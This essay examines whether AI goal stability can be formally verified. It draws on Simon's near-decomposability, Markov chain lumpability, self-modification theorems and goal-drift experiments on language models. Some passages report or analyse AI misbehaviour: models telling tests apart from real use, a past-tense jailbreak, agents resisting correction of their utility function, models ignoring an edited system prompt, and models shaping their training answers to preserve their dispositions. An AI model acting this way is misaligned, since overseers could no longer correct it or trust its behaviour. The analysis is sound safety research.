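# Whether goal stability can be verified in systems that are not nearly decomposable

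## The question and the argument behind it

An AI system has stable goals if it keeps pursuing and avoiding the same things when it meets new inputs, runs for a long time, goes through more training or modifies itself. In computer science, verifying a system means proving that it has a stated property in every case the proof covers. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report that draws on an expert workshop, lists, as one property worth verifying, that a system's goals stay the same when adversaries try to change them. It also records substantial scepticism at the workshop about formal proofs for AI, given how complex some modern systems are.

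Engineers usually prove things about a large system by studying its parts. This is easiest when the system is nearly decomposable, a term the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon gave to systems whose parts interact weakly enough to be studied almost separately. An AI's motivations may not be confined to one such part. They may arise from a great many components that all strongly affect one another, in which case it is unclear whether anyone could verify that the AI's goals will stay the same.

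### A goal that no part contains

A room with two machines in it shows what it means for a goal to sit in no part. A heater raises the temperature T, in degrees Celsius, at a rate of 2(22 − T) degrees per hour, so it works harder the further the room is below 22. A cooler lowers the temperature at a rate of T − 16 degrees per hour. The net rate of change is

2(22 − T) − (T − 16) = 60 − 3T.

The net rate is zero at T = 20, positive below 20 and negative above it, so the room settles at 20 degrees. There is no thermostat, and neither machine stores the number 20, though a visitor who watched only the thermometer would conclude that someone had set a thermostat to 20. The heater stores 22 and the cooler stores 16, and 20 is their average when the heater counts double. Halving the heater's strength changes the net rate to 38 − 2T, so the room settles at 19. The room would settle at 22 with only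 the heater running and at 16 with only the cooler.

It is still easy to prove that 20 is stable. If d is the gap between the room's temperature and 20 degrees, then d changes at the rate −3d, so it shrinks by a factor of about 20 every hour, whatever its starting size. This covers every starting temperature without measuring any of them. (A real heater cannot cool a room, so suppose that the heater switches off above 22 and the cooler switches off below 16. The room still ends at 20, because outside that range the one machine still running drives the temperature back in.) The same algebra shows that the resting point stays at 20 if the strength of both machines doubles, but moves if only one machine's strength changes.

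A module is a component, or a group of components, whose parts interact much more with each other than with the rest of the system. The room has no module that holds its goal, yet the proof still works, so a missing module does not by itself prevent proof. However, the room is an easy case because it has only two formulas, which anyone can add on one line.

Human body temperature may work in much the same way. In *Thermoregulation as a non-unified system*, the physiologist Imeri (2017) explains that he used to teach the subject with a set point, a target value wired into a control centre in the brain, but later replaced it with a newer account. In that account, independent loops, each with its own threshold, sense temperature and act on it. They have the temperature itself in common. Responses that use little energy, such as narrowing the blood vessels, start early, and those that use more,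 such as shivering, start only if the earlier ones have not been enough. The result is a "balance point", which Imeri compares to a cane stuck loosely in the ground with ropes pulling it in different directions. On this account, illness causes fever by shifting the loops' thresholds, which raises the balance point. A review of research on body heat, *Homeothermy, microclimate and heat tolerance*, likewise warns that "set point" can mislead if it implies a single fixed target.

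### What a trained network is

The AI systems at issue are mostly neural networks. A neuron in such a network is a small calculation that multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple fixed function to the sum. The resulting number is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the input to the next. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that in a network that processes images, the first layers might detect edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects.

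The weights start out more or less random, and an algorithm, rather than a programmer, adjusts them slightly whenever the network's output on a training example is wrong. After enough examples, the network can do things nobody wrote instructions for. Leading models have billions or trillions of weights.

Nobody writes a goal into the network either. The training algorithm uses an objective to decide how to change the weights, but that objective need not match what the finished network pursues or what the developers want. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a model trained to predict the next word of a text when its developers want a product that gives people accurate and helpful information. What the network ends up pursuing, if anything, depends on the finished weights. "Motivations" is shorthand for whatever in those weights disposes the system towards some outcomes and away from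 others.

A developer can look up every weight in a neural network, just as anyone can read a heater's temperature setting of 22, but it is difficult to work out what the weights do together. Networks represent information across neurons in what Bengio and colleagues call "a highly distributed way", which makes it hard to isolate the parts responsible for a given behaviour.

### Testing and proof

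The obvious way to find out whether a system keeps its goals is to test it in many situations. The classic argument against relying on such tests comes from *Notes on Structured Programming*, by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970). His university had installed a computer with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit numbers, and he asked how anyone could know that the circuit was correct. There are 2^54 possible pairs of numbers, and each multiplication took tens of microseconds, so trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a negligible fraction of those multiplications in its working life, but nobody knew in advance which ones, so all of them had to be right. Dijkstra argued that people who treat the circuit as a black box can only sample its behavior and may miss whole classes of critical cases, so a convincing demonstration has to use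 the circuit's internal structure.

The multiplier is small compared with the number of possible inputs to a language model. These models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible inputs just 20 tokens long, and current models accept inputs of many thousands. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026), a paper on verifying such models, makes the general point that the number of inputs grows exponentially with their length. Verifying a property means showing that it holds for every input in some domain, so a method that only queries the model, and must never wrongly approve it, may in the worst case have to try them all. According to the paper, verification becomes feasible only when the domain has a compact description that a proof can use, such as a set of grammatical rules.

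Testing models also presents a difficulty that testing multipliers does not. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish between tests and real use, so even a very large sample of behaviour under test may be a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere. Even when a model does not make this distinction, small changes in wording can change its behaviour. Researchers have bypassed a model's safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

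A proof needs more inputs than a test does. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) lists three: a model of the system, a model of its environment and a precise statement of the property. The verifier returns yes or no, and a no typically comes with a counterexample, which is a run of the system in which the property fails. For the room, the system is the pair of formulas, the environment contains no other source of heat or cold, and the property is that the temperature tends to 20.

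Verification always produces a conditional statement: if the environment satisfies certain assumptions, then the behaviour satisfies certain requirements (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*). A verified system can still disappoint people, because the assumptions may be false or the requirements may be the wrong ones. If someone opens a window when it is 5 degrees outside, the room also loses heat at T − 5 degrees per hour and settles at 16.25 degrees. The theorem about 20 degrees is still true, but it no longer applies. As an example of wrong requirements, Russell and colleagues mention a robot vacuum cleaner whose task is to clean up as much dirt as possible, and which therefore keeps dumping out its dirt and cleaning it up again. Similarly, a proof that a system keeps its goals would not show that those goals were good.

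### An agent with separate parts

Much of the hope for such proofs comes from a picture of AI that predates today's large networks, in which an agent consists of distinct modules. A world model predicts what would follow from each possible action, a utility function scores every outcome, and a planner picks the action with the highest expected score. This agent's goal is stored in one known place, so anyone can learn the goal by reading the utility function, and can try to prove that it won't change by showing that no other part of the program ever writes to that piece of memory. A separate proof could show that the planner chooses the action with the highest expected score.

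Russell and colleagues built on this picture. They hoped that engineers could verify the design of an AI system, especially one made up of separate components. Engineers would prove a guarantee for each component, then use the connections between components to derive what must hold for the whole system. The components they list include predictive models, utility functions, policies and learning elements. But they wrote that, for richer kinds of agents, the field lacked the formal algebra to define and compare possible designs. In the 2017 version of their paper, Seshia and colleagues found theories of compositional design for digital circuits and embedded systems, but none yet for AI-based systems.

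Dijkstra's 1969 working paper *Structured programming* shows why one would want to reason about a system through its parts. It considers a simple program with N steps in a row, each of the form "if some condition holds, do this, otherwise do that". Summarising the net effect of each step takes two pieces of reasoning, one for each branch, and combining the N summaries takes another N, which makes 3N in all. Without summaries, one has to follow every route through the program. There are 2^N routes with N actions on each, so this takes N × 2^N pieces of reasoning. For 20 steps, the first method takes 60 pieces and the second almost 21 million. Dijkstra wrote that if the labour of checking how the parts fit together still grows exponentially with their number, "we had better admit defeat".

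Engineers have since applied the method to systems that contain neural networks. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) proposes assume-guarantee reasoning, in which the proof about each component relies on stated assumptions about the rest, and those assumptions must then be proved separately. The networks in these systems are components of a larger machine. If an AI's motivations arise inside one large network, verifying them this way would require dividing the network itself, not just the machine around it.

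### The argument

The case against verifying goal stability in such networks has four premises:

1. Testing a sample of a system's behaviour cannot establish that its goals are stable.
2. Tractable proofs about large systems work by combining proofs about their parts.
3. Combining proofs in this way works only if the parts interact weakly.
4. No weakly interacting part carries a trained network's motivations.

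These premises are supposed to imply that nobody can tractably prove that a trained network's goals are stable. The room with the heater and the cooler is not a counterexample as it stands, because the premise about combining proofs concerns large systems, and the room is small enough for a person to reason about all at once.

Whether the premise about testing holds depends on how strictly "establish" is read, since a sample that doesn't cover every case might still support a good estimate. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) defends a similar premise, citing a result that finite observations cannot generally certify such properties over an open-ended range of inputs. The paper acknowledges that restricted systems may be easier to check.

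Whether large proofs must be built up from proofs about parts depends on whether there is any other way to do them, and on what "tractable" means. A proof used to count as tractable if experts could write it out in a reasonable time, but this has changed recently. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), an essay on methods for making software reliable, judges that the leading AI models of late 2025 crossed a threshold in formal proof. They can keep generating candidate proofs, and nobody needs to trust them, because a conventional program checks each candidate and rejects the bad ones. Dijkstra's standard, based on how fast the labour grows with the size of the system, is safer to use.

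The premise about weak interaction depends on what lets proofs combine. They might combine because the parts hardly affect one another, or because the parts affect one another, perhaps strongly, through an interface, a limited set of signals that a short statement can describe.

The last premise is an empirical claim about trained networks, so whether it holds depends on what researchers find inside them. It also depends on what counts as a part, which could be a single neuron, a layer, or perhaps a pattern across thousands of neurons.

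## What it means for a goal to be stable

Anyone who claims that a system's goals are stable has to specify the goals and the changes the system will go through. A goal property is a precise statement, true or false of a system, about what that system pursues or avoids, such as "the agent never buys shares in a coal company". The property is stable under a set of changes if it is true now and stays true whichever of those changes happen.

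Four sets of changes matter for AI systems. A system may receive new inputs, or it may run for a long time in one context, which for a language model is a single growing text that includes the model's own earlier outputs. It may also go through further training, or it may modify itself or build a successor that takes over its work. New inputs and long operation don't change a network's weights, so a proof or test concerns one fixed network, whereas training and self-modification replace it with a different one.

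A goal can be stable under one set of conditions but not another. A model might refuse to help with burglary whatever anyone types, but stop refusing after a few hours of training on conversations in which an assistant helps burglars. Even when only the inputs change, a model can keep its goal after reading hostile emails and abandon it after reading a record of another model's mistakes.

Repeated changes require a stronger result. Showing that today's system would keep the property through one round of training does not show that the property would survive the next round, which starts from different weights. To cover any number of rounds, one has to show that every system with the property would keep it through any single round.

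### Three things people call a goal

People often ascribe a goal to a system because of what it does. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) use the word this way in *AGI and Lock-in*, a report on whether advanced AI could make institutions last for millions of years. They say an AI has a goal if it systematically picks actions that are good at achieving it. The room with the heater and the cooler has the goal of staying at 20 degrees only in this sense. An ascribed goal supports claims about a system's behaviour, which an observer can test without examining the system's internals. But two systems that have behaved identically in every situation so far can behave differently in the next one.

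A goal can also be something inside the system that represents an outcome and steers behaviour towards it. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, stress that such a goal combines with knowledge. For example, a runner who wants to avoid injury starts to stretch after learning that stretching helps. Psychologists use this to tell goals from habits in rats. They move the water in a maze, and if a rat with little training stops going to the old spot, they take that as evidence that it represents the water as a goal. A represented goal is stable if the representation lasts and keeps steering behaviour, which nobody can check without first finding the representation.

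Finally, a programmer can store a goal as an explicit objective, like the modular agent's utility function. Stability can then mean that nothing ever overwrites that memory, which is the easiest claim to prove. However, overwriting the memory doesn't always change the goal. If an agent doubles all its utilities and adds five, it still ranks every gamble as before, and Abel and Ho conclude that two utility functions mean the same thing when they express the same preferences. The goal can also change without any overwriting. Finnveden and colleagues point out that most goals depend on the AI's other concepts, so if an AI's stored goal is to protect democracy and its concept of democracy shifts, it is unclear what happens to the goal.

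Nobody can verify that a system will keep its goal until someone writes the goal down as a property, and the choice of language for writing it matters. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from numerical rewards, the usual language is a reward function that depends only on the current situation and not on the history. Abel and Ho recount a theorem that some divisions of strategies into acceptable and unacceptable ones have no such reward function. For example, suppose an agent alternates between two rooms, each with a left and a right door, and its owner wants it to use the same side in both rooms but does not mind which. Suppose going left in the first room adds a to the total reward over time and going right adds b, while the same choices in the second room add c and d. The acceptable strategies earn a + c and b + d, and the unacceptable ones earn a + d and b + c. Both pairs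 add up to a + b + c + d, so the two acceptable strategies cannot both earn more than the two unacceptable ones. The property can be stated as "it uses the same side in both rooms", and a verifier could work with that.

### Agents that can rewrite themselves

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) gives the best-known reason to expect stable goals. It argues that advanced AI systems will tend to improve themselves, and will want to be clear about their goals before they do. Omohundro's conference talk, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), gives a short version of the argument. A change to an agent's own software affects everything it does afterwards. If an agent that loves books considers becoming one that burns them, it judges that future by its present love of books and rejects the change.

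Omohundro allowed three exceptions. An agent's utility function might refer to itself, for example by rewarding time during which the stored function is zero. Storing the function might take so much space that the agent deletes parts it never expects to use. Or an agent might make itself want revenge even when taking it would harm the agent, and show this to its rivals to deter them.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) turned the argument into theorems. In its model, an agent chooses at every step both an action in the world and the utility function, or the whole policy, that it will use at the next step. It can choose any utility function or policy, which is more freedom than a real agent would have. The paper's example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface with a bug. Typing a certain command replaces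 the agent's utility function with one that always returns 1.

Whether the agent types the command depends on how it values the future. Suppose that each game counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, so that winning every game from now on is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Suppose also that the agent wins 60% of its games while it cares about winning, and 10% once it has stopped caring. Everitt and colleagues distinguish three kinds of agent, which would value the two options like this:

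| Agent | Utility function it applies to the future | Who it expects to choose its later moves | Value of leaving itself alone | Value of typing the command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Makes no difference | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its present one | Itself, unchanged | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | Its present one | Its rewritten self | 6 | 1 |

Only the realistic agent has a reason to refuse to type the command. The hedonistic agent types it because no other option could score higher, and the ignorant agent is indifferent, so it might rewrite itself by accident.

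Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also choose optimally by the original utility function, in every situation the agent actually reaches. At each step of the proof, the agent has so far chosen optimally and could adopt a new policy that would act worse after some observation. Because the agent gives every observation some probability, adopting this policy has a strictly lower expected value than keeping the old one, so an optimal agent would not adopt it. The agent can still rewrite its code, for example to run faster, as long as its choices remain equally good.

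Because of this guarantee, a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct a utility function they got wrong. The guarantee doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened, and it relies on the model's assumption that the agent knows what each self-modification would do.

That last assumption is a serious one when the successor is smarter than the agent. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, argued in *New report* (2015) that an agent cannot predict a smarter successor's actions in detail, because if it could, it would already be as smart. They call this the Vingean principle. So the agent has to trust its successor on general grounds, for instance because the successor acts only when it can prove that an action is safe.

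An agent that relies on formal proof runs into a logical obstacle when it tries to approve a successor that uses the same proof system, T. Before building the successor, the agent wants to prove in T that, for every action, if T proves the action safe, then it is safe. But by Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T proves P, then P" only when T already proves P. The agent could therefore have its general guarantee only if T proved every action safe, including the unsafe ones. It could approve a successor with a weaker proof system, but then each generation would need a weaker system than the last. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described this obstacle in a 2013 draft. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) shows that a naive way around it can lead an agent to put off an important task forever, because each version trusts the next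 one to see that it gets done.

Agents that reason with probabilities avoid the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketched proofs that some of these agents never strictly prefer to modify themselves. Their most realistic result assumes that a self-modification changes the agent's response to just one observation and cannot trigger further modifications. It also assumes that the agent knows how good its future choice will be before knowing what the choice is, which they compare to knowing the value of your next chess move before you have found it. They write that such theorems have "a long way to go" before they can give significant practical advice.

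Everitt and colleagues and Demski and colleagues all start from an existing utility function, and work on agents that reason by proof starts from an explicit standard their actions must meet. Trained networks come with neither. Omohundro acknowledges that developers may leave a system's first goals implicit in an algorithm, but argues that a system that can foresee its own rewrites will try to make them explicit. Even if he is right, making them explicit is itself a change that someone would have to verify. A network with many competing dispositions might write down any of several utility functions, each of which fits some of its past behaviour, and under the theorems, whichever one it picked would be preserved.

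Self-modifying systems already exist in a modest form. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues describe coding agents that edit their own code, and a search that favours versions with better scores on software engineering benchmarks. A good benchmark score does not show that a goal property survived the edit. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes instead that every modification come with a proof, so that engineers can still prove things about the system as a whole. Using this approach to verify goal stability would require defining the goal property precisely enough to prove it.

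### How goals might drift

Finnveden and colleagues consider an AI whose goals are not stored separately from the rest of the system. Error correction can preserve a stored file almost perfectly, but it cannot prevent changes that come from processing data correctly. An AI that acts in the world has to learn facts and update its rules of thumb. Human values seem to be spread over many heuristics, intuitions and habits of thought. If an AI's values are too, it is hard to be confident that such learning will never change them.

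Finnveden and colleagues cannot rule out drift in a single AI, so they ask how an institution made of many AI systems could keep its goals even if some of the systems drift. The institution could frequently reset systems to a thoroughly tested state. For an important decision, it could start fresh copies of the original system, show them the evidence in different orders and see whether they agree. Systems that have learned a lot could work under supervisors that have learned less and would therefore be less likely to have drifted.

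Majority votes would deal with random drift. If each of five copies has an independent 1% chance of having drifted, the chance that at least three have is about 1 in 100,000. But if a persuasive argument changes one copy's values, it will probably change the others' too, so voting would achieve little. For such cases, Finnveden and colleagues suggest keeping the systems away from the argument. An institution that feared drift enough could stop all philosophical inquiry, though they hope few would. They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift if it wanted to. This judgement assumes large resources and a trustworthy original to return to.

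### Drift in a simulated investment fund

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured drift directly. They put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund and gave each a goal in its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before anything else. The goal was either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio, and no stock served both. They then pressured the models with emails from unhappy stakeholders and news of rivals doing well with the opposite strategy, but no message explicitly told a model to change its goal. The drift score measures how much less of its budget a model put into stocks that served its goal when it was under pressure. A fall from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2, and the maximum is 1.

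All four models drifted. With a plain prompt, the scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Adding a reminder that this was the model's "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly in every case.

In a harder test, the model had instructions to pursue profit for a while as a means to its emissions goal, and then to switch back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of profit-seeking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched back even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens, and never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs. Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost none of the wrong stocks when the switch was the only difficulty, but the longer it had pursued profit, the more of its old high-emission stocks it failed to sell. Haiku therefore kept its goal if the goal property concerns purchases, but not if it concerns what the fund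 owns.

Text length does not seem to be the main cause of drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with one endlessly repeated token, most of the drift disappeared. When they filled the phase with meaningless replies attributed to the model, drift grew with the number of replies, as if the models were copying patterns in their own past behaviour. They call this evidence only suggestive, since most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

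Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the pressure test on newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. With profit as the goal and a more explicit prompt, these all showed essentially no drift over 30 steps. Menon and colleagues then had them take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 steps, with its record still in the context. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift and generally made it worse. Only GPT-5.1 and the smaller GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal in the prompt. After a 32-step task with a change of goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps. Most of the others identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but did not sell what the fund already held.

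In another experiment, a model maximised profit for 15 steps, and then the experimenters edited its system prompt to ask for low emissions instead. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently carried on maximising profit. One could call that goal unusually stable, but the models lacked the property an operator would care about, which is pursuing whatever goal the system prompt states.

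Good results on one test did not reliably predict good results on another. When Menon and colleagues gave models contradictory instructions from the system prompt and the user, Qwen3-235B came third, behind the two GPT-5 models. Yet it was among the easiest to divert from its goal using another model's record. Such records had a different effect in a simulated emergency room than in the fund. In both studies the goals came from a prompt, so the results show how well models follow instructions over time but provide little evidence about goals that training has put into the weights.

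### Models that reason about their training

Training changes a model based on how it behaves during training, so a model that understands this has some influence over its future weights. Arike and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which language models sometimes tried to prevent changes to their values without a prompt telling them to. They take this as a sign that leading models may also have goals that came from training rather than from a prompt.

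Suppose a model judges one answer to be right but predicts that the grader will reward another. If it gives the answer it judges right, training will push it away from such answers. Giving the answer it predicts will be rewarded leaves less for training to correct, so the model may keep more of its original dispositions. This tactic would work whether those dispositions were good or bad.

If a model chose its answers in training to protect its utility function, further training would be harder to distinguish from self-modification. A realistic agent, in the sense of Everitt and colleagues, would choose its answers this way, so its good behaviour in training would be poor evidence of how it would behave afterwards.

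### What samples can show

The first premise of the argument against verification is that testing a sample of a system's behaviour cannot establish that its goals are stable. A sample can, however, show that they are not stable. For example, one run in which the agent buys coal shares refutes the claim that it never buys them.

Runs without a failure support a weaker conclusion. If the 240 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought no wrong stocks had been independent random draws from one range of situations, we could be 95% confident that it fails in less than about 1.2% of such situations. That rate would still allow up to about 12,000 failures in a million uses, and it would apply only to situations like those in the sample. When Arike and colleagues had the same model continue from transcripts by GPT-4o mini, it did buy the wrong stocks.

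Some situations can never be in the sample because the testers cannot produce them. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of a very large number that is the product of two primes. Nobody may be able to find the two factors today, but a system that is shown them can check them with one multiplication. A system could therefore behave well until someone shows it the factors of a particular published number, and no tester could trigger the bad behaviour in advance. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising a system whenever such an unprecedented input appears, or inspecting its internal computations rather than its behaviour.

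The premise is therefore right if "establish" means showing that a goal property holds in every case, but not if a well-supported upper limit on the failure rate is enough, provided that the sample resembles the situations the system will meet and the system behaves the same way in tests as in use. That limit applies only to the system the testers sampled. Further training or self-modification changes the weights, so the testers have to start again unless they have another reason to think the goal property survived the change.

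## Near-decomposability, or weak links between parts

The case against verification also assumes that proofs about a system's parts can be combined only if the parts interact weakly. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) defines weak interaction mathematically, so we can check what weak links do and don't guarantee.

### Simon's building

Simon imagined a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and thin partitions that insulate poorly divide each room into cubicles. At the start, the temperature varies widely from cubicle to cubicle. Several hours later, the cubicles within each room have almost the same temperature, though the rooms may still differ a lot. After several days, the temperature is nearly the same throughout the building.

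The equations for this use a matrix, a table with one row and one column for each cubicle. The entry for two cubicles is the rate at which heat flows between them per degree of temperature difference. It is large if only a partition separates them, small if a wall between rooms separates them, and zero if they are not adjacent. Listing the cubicles room by room puts all the large entries in square blocks along the diagonal. Simon calls the matrix nearly decomposable if no entry outside the blocks is larger than some small number ε.

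He stated that in a system with such a matrix, each block behaves approximately independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run its behaviour depends on them only in an aggregate way. For the first few hours, then, the temperatures of a room's own cubicles are enough to predict what happens in that room. After that, a single thermometer in each room is enough to predict temperatures throughout the building.

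The more links there are, the smaller ε has to be. A cubicle has only a few walls, but a neuron in a large network can receive signals from thousands of others, and 10,000 links of strength 0.001 add up to 10. Dayar and Stewart use a safer measure in *Quasi Lumpability, Lower-Bounding Coupling Matrices, and Nearly Completely Decomposable Markov Chains*. They add up the entries outside the block in each row and take the largest total.

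### A chain with four states

A Markov chain is a system that moves between states at random, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. In a four-state example, states 1 and 2 form one block and states 3 and 4 form the other. At each step, the chain moves to the other state in its block with probability 0.4, moves to the matching state in the other block (from 1 to 3, from 2 to 4, or the reverse) with probability ε, and otherwise stays where it is.

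| From | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 | To 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 − ε | 0.4 | ε | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 − ε | 0 | ε |
| 3 | ε | 0 | 0.6 − ε | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0 | ε | 0.4 | 0.6 − ε |

The gap between the blocks is the probability of being in the first block minus the probability of being in the second. At each step, each block passes a share ε of its probability to the other, so the gap shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ε. The gap between the odd-numbered and even-numbered states shrinks by a factor of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, because partners exchange 40% of their probability. These factors are eigenvalues of the matrix. The other two eigenvalues are 1, because the probabilities always add up to 1, and 0.2 − 2ε, which multiplies the difference between the imbalances inside the two blocks at each step.

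If ε is 0.01, three steps reduce differences within blocks to at most 0.8% of their original size, since 0.2³ = 0.008. The gap between blocks shrinks by only 2% per step and takes about 34 steps to halve. A chain that starts in state 1 has these chances of being in each state later on:

| Steps | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| 3 | 48.9% | 48.2% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
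| 34 | 37.6% | 37.6% | 12.4% | 12.4% |
| 200 | 25.4% | 25.4% | 24.6% | 24.6% |

Ando and Simon (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, proved that nearly decomposable systems behave this way in general. Such a system acts like a set of independent subsystems, one per block, combined with a smaller system with one variable per block. Hartfiel (1996), in *Proof of the Simon-Ando Theorem*, states the result compactly using the matrix's powers, which hold the probabilities of getting from any state to any other in a given number of steps. As the power rises, the rows within each diagonal block soon become almost identical, so it no longer matters where in a block the chain started. Much later, all the rows become alike, and the starting block no longer matters either.

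In *Simon-Ando Decomposability and Fitness Landscapes*, Shpak, Stadler and colleagues distinguish two properties that hold over different periods. A system is decomposable while one can predict each block without looking at the others. It is aggregable once a single number per block is enough to work out the probability of every state. At step 1 the four-state chain is decomposable but not aggregable, at step 3 it is both, and by step 34 it is only aggregable.

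A prediction about one block alone therefore stays accurate only for a number of steps that is small compared with 1/ε, which is 100 here. This makes it hard to show that a goal will survive long operation, because by then the weak links will have had time to matter.

### The error in treating blocks as units

In the chain above, both states of a block have the same chance of leaving it. Suppose instead that the chain moves between states 1 and 3 with probability 0.02 and has no direct link between states 2 and 4. The average chance of leaving a block is still 0.01, so a two-state chain that switches with probability 0.01 should be a good approximation. It is not exact, because the true chance of leaving depends on which state of the block the chain is in.

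Courtois's *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems* (1975) relates the accuracy of such approximations to the strongest coupling between blocks and to the blocks' internal structure. For instance, a block that nearly splits in two settles slowly, so links to other blocks can disturb it before it settles. According to *Near complete decomposability* (1997), the error of Courtois's method is of order ε, so halving the strength of the weak links roughly halves the error.

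*Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains* (Michel and Siegle, 2024) bounds the approximation error after any number of steps. The error is the sum, over all states, of the absolute difference between the approximate and true probabilities. When the approximation is itself a Markov chain, this error grows by at most a fixed amount per step, which can be calculated from the two matrices.

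For the lopsided chain, that amount is 0.02. If the chain starts evenly spread over one block, the error after ten steps is at most 0.2. After 100 steps the bound is 2, which is the largest possible error, so it is no longer useful. The actual error stays below 0.03. Michel and Siegle show that their bound is tight in general, so a better bound would have to use a particular property of the chain, such as its symmetry.

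### Exact laws without weak links

If ε is raised to 0.3 in the symmetric chain, the gap between blocks shrinks to 0.4 times its previous size at each step. One of the two patterns of difference within blocks shrinks at the same rate, and changes sign each time because its eigenvalue is −0.4. There is no longer a period in which the blocks have settled internally but have hardly affected each other, so the chain is not nearly decomposable in any useful sense. After three steps from state 1, the chances of being in the four states are 25.2%, 28%, 25.2% and 21.6%.

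The blocks still follow an exact law. From either state in a block, the chance of crossing to the other block is 0.3 and the chance of staying is 0.7, so the blocks form a two-state chain. Someone who knows only the current block can predict future blocks as well as someone who knows the exact state, which makes this chain a simple example of a closed level.

A system is lumpable if one can group its states so that the groups follow exact laws of their own. For a Markov chain, this requires that the states in a group all have the same total probability of moving to any given other group. The links between groups can be strong or weak. Dayar and Stewart give an example with four states in which the groups are {1, 3} and {2, 4}. State 1 moves to state 2 with probability 0.3 and to state 4 with probability 0.1. For state 3 these probabilities are swapped, so both states leave their group with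 probability 0.4. States 2 and 4 both leave theirs with probability 0.7, so the chain is more likely to leave that group than to stay in it.

Conversely, a nearly decomposable chain need not be lumpable. The lopsided chain isn't, because state 1 leaves its block with probability 0.02 and state 2 never does. However, Dayar and Stewart proved that nearly decomposable chains are always almost lumpable, because if all the chances of leaving a block are small, they can't differ by much. In their example, an eight-state matrix from Courtois, the three states in the first block move to the second with probabilities 0.0009, 0.0009 and 0.0003, so the mismatch is 0.0006. They expect only a small percentage of the chains that come up in practice to be exactly lumpable.

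A short proof about the whole can therefore exist even when the blocks interact strongly, which counts against the premise that only weakly interacting parts allow tractable proofs. For example, the two-state chain is enough to prove that the four-state chain with ε = 0.3 spends half its time in each block in the long run.

The right grouping can be hard to find. In Dayar and Stewart's example, only one of the three ways to divide the four states into pairs works, and it can't be identified from the sizes of the entries. There are 92,378 ways to divide 20 states into two groups of ten. Sledge and Príncipe (2019), in *Reduction of Markov Chains using a Value-of-Information-Based Approach*, note that finding the best grouping quickly becomes intractable as the number of states rises, so they use an approximate method.

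An exact reduction of a Markov chain need not group its states. Sonnentag (2025), in *Finding the Smallest Possible Exact Aggregation of a Markov Chain*, looks for smaller systems whose variables are weighted mixtures of the original states, and which need not be Markov chains themselves. A search restricted to groups would miss these. Near-decomposability has a similar weakness, since whether a matrix has blocks can depend on which quantities one treats as the parts.

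### The two watchmakers

Simon used a story about two watchmakers to argue that we should expect complex systems to have a hierarchy of parts within parts. Hora and Tempus each make watches of about 1,000 parts, and phone calls from customers often interrupt them. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch, so when he is interrupted he loses only the unit he is working on.

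Suppose there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time either man adds a part. Tempus finishes a watch in about 44 out of every million attempts, while Hora finishes nine out of ten of his units. Hora needs 111 units per watch, but he loses only about five parts' worth of work per interruption, compared with 100 for Tempus. Simon concluded that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long. His estimate undercounts the work in the units Hora finishes. If we count every part either man tries to add, Tempus needs about 2.3 million per watch and Hora about 1,200, so the ratio is nearer 2,000.

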